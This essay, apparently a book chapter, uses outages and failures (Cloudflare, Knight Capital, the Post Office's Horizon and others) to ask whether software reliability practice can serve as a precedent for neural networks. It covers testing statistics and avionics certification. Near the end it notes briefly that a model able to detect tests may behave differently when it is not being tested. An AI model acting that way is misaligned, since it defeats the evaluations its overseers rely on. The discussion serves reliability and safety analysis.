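Cloudflare handles web traffic for many other companies' sites. Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change was an improvement, but it made an existing query return duplicate rows. Cloudflare used this query to build a file of "features", the characteristics that a machine-learning model uses to estimate whether a visitor is a bot. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software reading it allowed no more than 200. With the duplicates there were more than 200, and the software stopped with an unhandled error. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled, although 60 features would have to more than triple to pass 200.)

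Cloudflare sends a new feature file to its entire network every few minutes so that it can respond to new bots. Because it was rolling out the permissions change gradually, each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network kept failing and recovering, which made the problem harder to diagnose. The engineers suspected an attack, and then Cloudflare's status page, which is hosted elsewhere, coincidentally went down too. They eventually restored an old feature file. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, about three hours after the trouble began, and everything was working by 17:06.

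Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no error page, but every visitor got a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away real people. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, less than three weeks later (ThousandEyes, 2025).

### Errors that programmers had foreseen

Cloudflare's software correctly detected that the file was too large but mishandled the error. This seems to be common. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error that need not have been serious and mishandled it. Only 25 percent of the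 other failures involved mishandled errors.

Many of the mistakes were elementary. In 25 percent of the catastrophic failures, the code that should have handled the error ignored it or only logged it. In another 8 percent, the code shut down the entire system unnecessarily. In 2 percent, a programmer had left a comment such as "TODO" instead of writing code to handle the error, and one of these failures brought down 4,000 machines. Running the error-handling code even once in a test would have exposed a further 23 percent. In total, simple testing could have caught 58 percent of the catastrophic failures, in the paper's words, "even without an understanding of the software design".

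This is good evidence that engineers can prevent many serious failures without understanding the whole system, although with only 48 cases, the 58 percent could be off by more than ten points either way. Yuan and colleagues also wrote a program called Aspirator that searches code for these elementary mistakes. In nine systems it found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, and developers fixed or confirmed 143 of the 500. But Aspirator works because programmers write their responses to errors in recognisable places, so nobody could search a neural network's weights in the same way.

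The other 34 percent of the catastrophic failures involved complex bugs in situations the developers hadn't anticipated. In one failure, a machine with faulty memory reported that nearly every block of data it read was corrupt. The central server accepted these reports and marked good data as lost for everybody.

A short automated test could reproduce 77 percent of the study's 198 failures, and in 84 percent the logs recorded all the events that had led to the failure. These figures may make diagnosis look easier than it is. Yuan and colleagues chose only failures that developers had confirmed and resolved, so a failure that nobody could explain was less likely to be included.

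### Restoring a service and repairing it

Engineers can often restore a service before they understand why it failed. At 13:05, Cloudflare's engineers reduced the damage by routing some services around the failing software, half an hour before they felt confident which file was causing the failure. At AWS, engineers finished turning off the address-updating system in every other region about three hours after DynamoDB came back. Howard said they still didn't know exactly what the race condition was, only that there was one and that it could happen anywhere.

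AWS's engineers did need to be able to find things in the system. They received hundreds of alarms and took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. Many of their repair tools were built on the assumption that the Enactor was working. The address records had long random identifiers as names, which suited the machines but slowed down tired people reading them in the middle of the night.

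Restoring the old version usually removes the trigger of a failure but leaves the underlying fault. After CrowdStrike withdrew its file, the sensor could still have crashed on any other file that used the 21st value. AWS's race condition also remained in its code in every region. To remove these faults, somebody had to find the faulty code and explain why it was wrong.

CrowdStrike's crash record identified the faulty program and the bad memory address, and the company's engineers could compare the definition with the code that supplied the values. Cloudflare's engineers found a query that didn't specify which database it meant. The AWS fault was harder to diagnose, because a test could run a million times without producing the fatal sequence. AWS's engineers gave the logs to Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, which identified the first failure at 6:49 UTC. The outage had started at 6:48,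 so this failure was an effect rather than the cause, but it helped the engineers work out where to look.

They then wrote a formal model with Amazon Q's help. A formal model is a mathematical description of the system that a computer can check for forbidden states. The model showed that the original design was correct and that the code had gradually diverged from it over the years. They compared the two and found the discrepancies that mattered. They had a fix by 22 October and had installed it everywhere by 28 October.

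Three outages are a small sample, and the companies wrote the accounts themselves. Still, the accounts suggest that software has succeeded without anyone understanding whole systems, and that engineers can often detect a failure and undo the latest change with little understanding even of the part that failed. Cloudflare's engineers, for example, restored traffic without having to explain how the bot-detection model produced its scores, because the fault was in the ordinary software around it. Repairing the faults, however, relied in all three cases on code that people could read and on a statement of what that code should have done. If the fault had been in the model's weights, Cloudflare could still have gone back to an older model, but its engineers would have had no line of code to correct.

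## Financial platforms and the errors they can reverse

Many banks still keep their customers' accounts with programs written in the 1970s and 1980s, often in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Most of the people who wrote them have retired. Some of these programs are probably dead in Naur's sense. They produce the right balances every night, but few people could change them intelligently.

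Banks keep their old software partly because nobody has a complete specification for building a replacement. Suppose a bank once sold a savings account that pays a bonus in any year without a withdrawal, and 300 customers still have one. The rule for what counts as a withdrawal may now exist only in the code. A new program must reproduce that rule and thousands like it, and the bank must move millions of accounts to the new program while customers keep making payments.

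### TSB's move to a new platform

The British bank TSB attempted such a move in April 2018. It had been renting systems from its former owner, Lloyds, and switched to a platform run by Sabis, the IT arm of its new owner, Banco Sabadell. Up to 1.9 million customers then couldn't bank online, some for several weeks, according to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. The regulator's final notice, *TSB Bank plc* (2022), counts 225,492 complaints over the following year. Service didn't return to normal until 10 December, more than seven months after the move.

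TSB's board commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to review the failure, and the bank published the review (TSB, 2019). It found that the new system was "neither stable nor complete" and that Sabis wasn't ready to operate it (Credit Strategy, *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds*). Sabis had tested only one of the platform's two data centres. It had recommended this to avoid interrupting TSB's cash machines (FStech, *TSB publishes damning IT migration review*). TSB accepted that tests across both centres might have exposed the faults. One member of the board at the time replied that if the findings were right, Sabis had "rolled the dice" and kept the decision from the board (Scottish Financial Review, *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report*, 2019).

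The failure cost TSB £330 million in compensation, fraud losses and other expenses, according to Lunn (2019), in *TSB board "lacked common sense" before IT meltdown*. IBM analysed the failure and contrasted it with another bank's migration, which Computer Weekly describes. That bank ran several trial migrations, reversed them and fixed what had gone wrong. It then opened the new system to the project team, then to staff, and later to customers.

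TSB's new platform was unreliable on its first day, even though its programmers should have been much easier to find than those of a forty-year-old program. In an old program, people have already repaired most of the faults that ordinary business exposes. This supports the view that use and repair can matter more than understanding, at least for a program whose work changes little from year to year.

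### How often banks fail

Old systems fail too. Computer Weekly's *Big bank systems down for over 800 hours in last two years* reports that 56 percent of online payments at Barclays failed during a three-day outage in early 2025 because the bank's mainframes had slowed severely.

After that outage, the Treasury Committee, a group of British MPs, asked nine banks and building societies for their records. The total was at least 803 hours of unplanned outages in two years, according to the BBC's *Banks to pay customers millions after month's worth of IT outages*, without counting the Barclays failure or one at Lloyds the following month. Cyprus Mail's *Britain's top banks clocked up 33 days worth of IT glitches* (2025) gives the number of incidents as at least 158. This works out at about 45 hours a year for each bank, compared with the 53 minutes that a 99.99 percent availability target allows.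 (The comparison is rough, since many of the incidents probably affected only some services.)

ICAEW's *Resilience of banking* reports that the two causes banks gave most often were trouble at outside suppliers and planned changes to systems. In an earlier report, covered in ITPro's *MPs blast 'unacceptable' rise in online banking failures*, MPs had warned about the risks of keeping old systems and of badly managed moves to new ones.

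In most outages, customers can't reach their money for a while, but the balances are still correct when the service comes back. Banks have much stronger defences against wrong balances than against downtime, and most of those defences are outside the code.

### Checks on the books

The oldest defence is double-entry bookkeeping, in which every transaction consists of entries that cancel out. If Alice pays Bob £50, the bank records −50 on her account and +50 on his, so the sum of all changes should be zero at the end of the day. If a program takes £50 from Alice and crashes before crediting Bob, the sum is −50, and a clerk can see that something is wrong without knowing how the program works. But if the program credits Barbara instead of Bob, the sum is still zero, so this check doesn't catch the error.

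Banks use reconciliation to catch errors of that kind, which means comparing their own records with somebody else's. If one bank's records show 10,412 payments to another bank today and the other bank's show 10,411, staff at both banks look for the missing payment. The comparison can reveal an error even if neither bank understands its own software, provided that the two programs don't share the same fault. Daily reconciliation also limits how long an error can grow.

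When the staff find a mistake, they usually correct it by adding an equal and opposite entry, so the books show both the error and its correction. The law also generally lets a bank take back money that it credited by mistake, and British banks must normally refund payments that a customer didn't authorise. In financial markets, brokers set limits on how much a trader or program may buy, and exchanges halt trading in a share whose price moves too far too fast.

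An error can be reversed only if the records survive, along with somebody who can use them, which is one reason to doubt that the precedent extends to the worst failures of AI. Some harms can't be reversed even then, such as the exposure of private information, which no opposite accounting entry can undo. On the night of 11 March 2026, Lloyds installed a defective change. If two customers asked for their transactions within a small fraction of a second of each other, one might see the other's. Computer Weekly's *Lloyds admits coding fault exposed customer transactions* reports that this may have affected as many as 447,936 customers, and that about 114,000 clicked through to details of individual payments. Lloyds found no evidence that anybody had lost money. By April it had paid 5,250 customers a total of £201,000 in goodwill, according to Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Bank compensates another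 1,625 customers after 'alarming' data breach*.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It lost more than $460 million because of about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission traced the loss to a feature that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. (Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, which are in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).)

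Knight's order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders and filled each by sending one or more "child" orders to the markets. Its Power Peg feature sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would send child orders without limit if anything switched it on.

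Nothing activated Power Peg for seven years. In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician installed the new code on only seven of the eight SMARS servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. An order with the flag set to "yes", which was meant to use the new feature, would therefore still activate Power Peg on the eighth server.

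The programme began on 1 August. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the market opened, the eighth server began sending child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it couldn't pass this on to SMARS. Power Peg handled 212 parent orders and made more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order.

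Knight's staff searched for the cause while SMARS went on trading. At one point they made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The old version contained the fault, and orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", so those servers started running Power Peg too. Knight had installed the new code in stages over several days, but this did not reveal the problem, presumably because no live orders used the flag until the programme started.

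An automatic limit would have done more. Trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an unfilled order went into a holding account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop trading. Staff had to notice the breach on a monitoring screen that didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight had unintended holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion more of others than it owned. These positions grew by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have halted trading after about one second. It would have worked without anyone knowing that Power Peg existed, and it would work just as well if a neural network were sending the orders.

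Knight had also missed a warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem but didn't check more broadly whether its systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under a rule that requires brokers to have controls against such orders.

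Knight couldn't escape the loss by reversing its trades. Exchanges can cancel trades at plainly mistaken prices, but many of Knight's were at fairly ordinary prices, and the people on the other side had bought or sold in good faith. The market recovered, but Knight had trouble meeting its capital requirements, and its parent company merged with another trading firm within a year.

### Horizon

Reconciliation can show that two records disagree, but somebody still has to find out which is wrong. For many years, the British Post Office got this wrong. Postmasters run most of its branches under contract, and in 1999 it began to install Horizon, a Fujitsu system, to keep the branches' accounts. If Horizon showed that a branch should have £10,000 in cash and the postmaster counted £7,000, either £3,000 had gone missing or Horizon was wrong. The Post Office held that the money was missing and that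 the postmaster owed it. When two banks disagree, each can produce its own ledger, but the postmaster's accounts were kept in Horizon.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon was introduced that it could show losses that weren't real. Postmasters began complaining about it almost immediately. For all practical purposes, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". From 2000 to 2013 it relied on that data to prosecute people in England and Wales, and other authorities did the same in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held thousands more liable for losses.

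An accounting system can be right nearly all the time and still report many false shortfalls. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week and Horizon shows a false shortfall in 1 balance in 10,000. That makes 52 false shortfalls a year, or 676 in thirteen years. If thefts cause real shortfalls equally often, half of all shortfalls are false. The Post Office could have cited an accuracy of 99.99 percent, but a court could have learned almost nothing from that figure about whether a particular postmaster was a thief.

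In 2019, twenty years after Horizon was introduced, the High Court judge Mr Justice Fraser accepted the main contentions of 555 claimants who had sued the Post Office, including those about the system's reliability. Horizon's faults were easier to deny than a crash of every machine would have been, because each false shortfall looked like one person's dishonesty or carelessness.

The Post Office probably denied the faults partly because it didn't understand its system, since the people best placed to understand Horizon worked for Fujitsu. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because the inquiry also found that a number of senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that Horizon could make such errors. Williams has left the detailed evidence for later volumes, which were still some months away according to *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026).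 It already seems clear that postmasters had great difficulty proving a fault in a system they couldn't examine. If a neural network had kept the accounts, even an honest operator might have been unable to tell them why a figure was wrong.

The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that the government had announced more than £1 billion in payments to postmasters by June 2025. The inquiry has found a real possibility that Horizon contributed to 13 suicides. Courts can quash convictions and the Post Office can repay false debts, but postmasters cannot recover the years they lost in the meantime.

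The Post Office still uses a version of Horizon from 2017. Williams began hearing evidence assuming that this version was more robust than the earlier ones. After evidence from Fujitsu and from postmasters who use it, he wrote that this assumption may no longer be wholly justified.

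## How much reliability testing can demonstrate

Suppose the Post Office wants to find out whether a new version of Horizon reports shortfalls that don't exist. Its testers make up a branch's records, so they know how much cash the branch should have, and check whether Horizon calculates the same figure. They do this 10,000 times, and Horizon is right every time. But if it reports a false shortfall in one balance out of 10,000 on average, the testers still had a 37 percent chance of seeing no errors.

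Let p be the probability that a system fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes, and at some value of p its chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If p were larger than 3/n, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty, so a clean run gives 95 percent confidence that p is at most 3/n. For Horizon, the limit is 3 false shortfalls per 10,000 balances. With 10,000 branches balancing every week, that rate could still produce three false shortfalls a week, or 156 a year.

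To show that failures are ten times rarer, the testers need ten times as many clean tests.

### A billion hours

Aviation's target is for each system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of flight. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a given system. The total risk is higher because an aircraft has many systems.

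By the 3/n rule, testers would need to run a system for about three billion hours without a failure to show that it meets this target. On one machine, that would take about 340,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy of the system should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies would reduce the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought the expense would rarely allow more than ten copies.

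They found an exception for systems that rarely receive input. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing an hour of flight means running many inputs. If a system handled one input a month, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take only about 16 days. But few real-time control systems receive input so rarely.

### Even odds

The 3/n rule doesn't give the chance that a system will go on working. To calculate that, people need some opinion about its failure rate before the test, which they then adjust to fit the result. Littlewood and Strigini began with something close to ignorance, treating every possible failure rate λ as equally plausible. A system with failure rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so a clean test of t₀ hours makes high rates much less plausible. Averaging over all the rates, weighted by how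 plausible they now are, gives the chance of surviving another t hours:

∫ t₀e^(−λt₀) × e^(−λt) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t), with λ running from 0 to infinity

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for another million is only about one in a thousand.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that nobody is really this ignorant. So they also asked what an engineer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million more. In one of their examples, the engineer already had to give it a 46 percent chance before the test, so the test added four percentage points.

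### Testing and repairing

Testers usually repair the faults they find, so a program should become more reliable as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and the average time to the next failure, estimated with a statistical model, was 289 units. By the 130th failure, it had run for 74,364 units, nearly twelve times as long, but the estimated average had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054 units.

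This happens because the faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first. In 1984, Ed Adams published a study of failure reports for nine widely used IBM products. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprints his figures. About a third of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of use. Adams could see them only because so many customers were running the same programs.

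Suppose a program has 1,000 faults, each of which causes a failure about once every 5,000 years. Together they will cause a failure about every five years. Fixing the fault behind one of those failures leaves 999 others, so nobody will notice the difference. The repair may also cause new failures. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most of the failures he studied to attempts to fix earlier ones.

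Adams's figures help explain why software with many latent faults can still work well. Faults that surface less often than about once in 1,500 years accounted for 61.6 percent of the fixes but only 2.9 percent of the failures that a typical user would see, while 1.4 percent of the fixes dealt with more than half of those failures. Testers who imitate ordinary use can therefore make a program much better for ordinary users by repairing a few faults, without knowing how the program works. This is good evidence for the view that software is a precedent for neural networks.

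It doesn't help much with the billion-hour target. Five thousand years is only about 44 million hours, so a single fault of the rarest kind that Adams recorded would exceed the target more than twentyfold, if the failure it caused was catastrophic. (The data are also old and come from one company. Derek Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny but one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM knew because it charged customers by machine usage.)

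### Three programs and a vote

Engineers who cannot test a whole system to one failure in a billion could perhaps combine programs that they can test. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the system uses whichever answer most of the versions give. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about 3 × (10⁻⁶)² of inputs, or three in a trillion. Testers would need to run each version only a few million times, and could then calculate the combined system's failure rate.

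*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports an experiment on whether such failures are independent. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for an anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss it with one another, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

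Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Students made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four compared two angles by comparing their cosines, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places.

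They kept their claims modest because the programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. The result showed that voting may help much less than the calculation suggests, but not that it is useless.

AI can now produce the versions cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents based on 23 different models, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected. Using different programming languages hardly helped. According to Shape of Code, there were 426 shared failures among the Pascal programs alone, 424 among the Python programs and 424 among the Rust programs. Nearly all of these inputs must therefore have caused failures in all three languages.

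Voting still helped. Over the million tests, single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three failed 131 times. More than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure.

Engineers can't avoid this by first testing whether their versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and that fail together once in ten million hours. Someone who tested them for 100 years would most likely never see them fail together. If that person then assumed independence, they would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

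### Thirty thousand clean tasks

Suppose a company tests an AI model on 30,000 tasks and finds no serious failure. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 10,000. If the company then uses the model in a service that handles ten million tasks a day, there could be 1,000 serious failures a day.

To show that failures will occur no more than about once a day, the company would need to run 30 million tests without a failure. If a person took one minute to judge each answer, the work would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. The company could use another model as the judge, but then it would have to test that model too.

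One option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear industry guidelines that did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Roughly 30,000 tests without a failure can support that level of reliability. Any further reliability had to come from separate safeguards.

### What else people can know

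Engineers rarely rely on tests alone, and they also know something about the design. If that knowledge gives them good reason to think a system is very reliable before testing, Littlewood and Strigini's calculation shows that a fairly short test may be enough.

Physics lets engineers infer that a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 20. Software doesn't allow this kind of inference, since a program can handle 19 and 21 correctly and fail on 20. Past success with the same development method is some evidence that a new system will be suitable, but weaker evidence than people might expect. If a method has produced n suitable systems in n attempts, and people began with no opinion about it, they should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next system will be unsuitable.

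People can also read the program. If they find that it treats payments above £1 million differently, they know to test some. Reading a short, simple program may give them good reason to trust it before they run it. They can't yet read most of a neural network this way, so any confidence they have before running one has to come mainly from experience with earlier networks. A new network may differ from those in ways that matter.

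Measuring reliability can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that people can measure it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

Neural networks have one advantage in testing. Ordinary code usually either fails on a given input or doesn't, and a tester who sees it pass can't tell whether it nearly failed. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and answer it once. Testers can learn something from a query even if the model never gives a bad answer, by estimating how likely one is.

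Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict failures that their tests were too small to reveal. For each test query, they measured the probability p that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour. They then converted the ten highest probabilities to scores, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. They fitted a line to the ten points and extended it to estimate how risky the worst query in a much larger set would be.

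One set of trials tested forecasts of whether people could get a model to explain how to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. When 900 queries were used to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across a wider range of settings, 72 percent were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

This is progress, since counting failures would often have found none. But a factor of ten is a large error when deciding whether a system is safe enough. The forecasts also covered at most about a thousand times as many tasks as the test. For a test of 30,000 tasks, that would be 30 million, or three days' work for the service that handles ten million a day. The method also works only for behaviours that somebody has thought of and can recognise in an answer.

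### When use differs from the tests

Evidence of reliability accumulates much faster when a product is in wide use than in a laboratory. A million machines running continuously reach three billion hours of operation in 125 days. Littlewood and Strigini accept that wide use has shown some complex products to be extremely reliable. American telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

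The drawback is that the evidence arrives after people have begun to depend on the product, so they have to be able to survive the failures it reveals. Each new version also weakens the evidence, because a change may introduce a new fault.

Even a vast number of failure-free hours can mislead. The faulty CrowdStrike sensor ran on customers' machines for five months before the outage of July 2024. If only a tenth of the more than 8 million machines that crashed had run it for all that time, they would have run it for nearly three billion hours without this failure, enough to meet the billion-hour target by the 3/n rule. Then CrowdStrike sent out a file unlike any the sensor had read before, and the machines crashed at nearly the same time.

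The rule failed because it assumes that the tests match the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in ordinary use. Littlewood and Strigini's even odds and the forecasts of Jones and colleagues depend on the same assumption. A payroll program that runs every day and mishandles 29 February can work 1,460 times in a row. The rule would then put its chance of failing the next day at no more than about 0.2 percent, but if that day is 29 February, the program is certain to fail.

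Testers can deal with this by setting the clock forward, if they think of it. In the mailing-list discussion where Derek Jones described Adams's data, Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, gave the year 2000 as a similar example. He advised designing tests that cover the conditions both before and after the change. He noted that a program may also depend on things nobody knows about, such as a satellite signal used by a borrowed code library, and he knew of no general solution.

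People can start using software differently even if the software stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system may be much more reliable at one site than at another, because people do different things with it. The customers of an AI service may begin by asking it to summarise reports and later let it pay their bills. The company can learn very little from 30,000 error-free summaries about how reliably the service will make payments.

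Attackers cause a worse mismatch between tests and real use, because they look for inputs that the tests left out. A model that can detect tests may also behave differently when it doesn't detect one. Running more tests of the same kind, even three billion of them, doesn't solve either problem.

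## Avionics software and certification by process

No practical test can show that an aircraft system meets aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. So regulators approve aircraft software mainly by reviewing how developers wrote and checked it, rather than by measuring its failure rate. This is called process-based certification.

In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only complete aircraft and engines, not software by itself, because many hazards come from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems. Engineers first assess what would happen to the aircraft if a system failed or did the wrong thing, and this determines how carefully they must develop that system's software.

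### From hazards to levels

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures into five classes by their effects and limits how often each may occur. The software standard, DO-178, has five matching levels, from A to E. The last column of the table gives the number of requirements, called objectives, that Rushby counts at each level of DO-178B, the 1992 version. (DO-178C, which followed in 2012, keeps the levels.)

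| Class of failure | Typical worst effect | Limit per flight hour | Level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 65 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 57 |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | 28 |
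| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | 0 |

The limit of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems that can each fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible catastrophic failures. For none of them to be likely during the life of the fleet, each must happen less than about once in 10⁷ × 100 = 10⁹ hours.

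Manufacturers now build some aircraft types by the thousand. If 5,000 aircraft flew the same hours, and all 100 failures happened as often as the limit allows, the fleet would have about 50 catastrophes over its life, on average. Rushby notes that regulators have kept the old figure anyway.

The FAA also rejects any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. It counts several failures as one unless engineers can show that they are independent, so failures with a common cause count as a single failure.

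### What Level A requires

Engineers used to find design errors by exhaustive testing and direct inspection, and the FAA accepts that this still works for simple systems. In a complex system, testers may be unable to list every possible state, or there may be too many states to test. Developers can then rely on "development assurance", planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the code.

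Spoilers are panels on top of the wings that rise after landing to help slow the aircraft, and they must not rise by accident in flight. A software team might write a high-level requirement that the spoilers rise only if the pilot has armed them and either the wheels are spinning or the landing gear is carrying weight. The team then writes low-level requirements, which specify details such as how fast a wheel must turn to count as spinning, and programmers write the code from these. At Level A, people must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to a requirement.

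*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, describes what DO-178C adds at each level. Level D concentrates on whether the finished program meets its high-level requirements. Level C adds low-level requirements and checks of the source code. At Level B, someone independent of the developers must confirm many of the results, including the accuracy of the algorithms. Level A requires independent confirmation of more results and much more thorough testing of the code's structure.

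For software that could bring down an aircraft, someone has to understand every part well enough to explain why it is there, and someone else has to check much of that explanation.

### Four tests instead of eight

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code its tests have exercised. Suppose the spoiler code contains the decision "A and (B or C)". A means that the pilot has armed the spoilers, B that the wheels are spinning, and C that the landing gear is carrying weight. Exhaustive testing needs 2³ = 8 tests. Level A instead requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, define this as showing that each condition can "independently and correctly affect the outcome". Four tests are enough:

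| Test | A: armed | B: wheels spinning | C: weight on gear | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and their results differ, so A affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. According to LDRA, which sells testing tools, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests. For 20 conditions, 21 tests might be enough instead of 1,048,576.

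The four tests can still miss a mistake. If the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes "(A and B) or C", the code passes all four tests, and the tests even achieve full MC/DC on it. But the spoilers will rise whenever the landing gear is carrying weight, even if the pilot has not armed them. Replacing test 2 with a test in which only C is true would expose the mistake. A reviewer who compared the code with the requirement would also find it.

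Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* describes a survey in which many developers thought MC/DC was difficult and exorbitantly expensive. Rushby's *Scientific Certification* reports a suggestion that MC/DC's real purpose is to force people to write very detailed requirements. Testers have to derive their tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so if the requirements are vague, the tests won't reach every branch.

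The same procedure exposes code that no requirement calls for, because no test derived from a requirement will run it. Knight Capital's abandoned Power Peg feature was such code.

A neural network would easily meet this standard. The code that runs it does much the same arithmetic on every input and has few branches, so a handful of tests could cover all of it. But those tests would show very little about the network's behaviour, which depends on the weights.

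### The safety record

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, counted 95 accidents in about 37 million scheduled departures in 2024. Ten were fatal, or about one per 3.7 million departures. If a flight lasts two hours on average, that is one fatal accident in more than seven million hours. Rushby gives a rate of about one serious accident per million hours for the generation of aircraft before software took over so many functions. (The comparison is loose. A serious accident need not be fatal, and much besides software has changed.)

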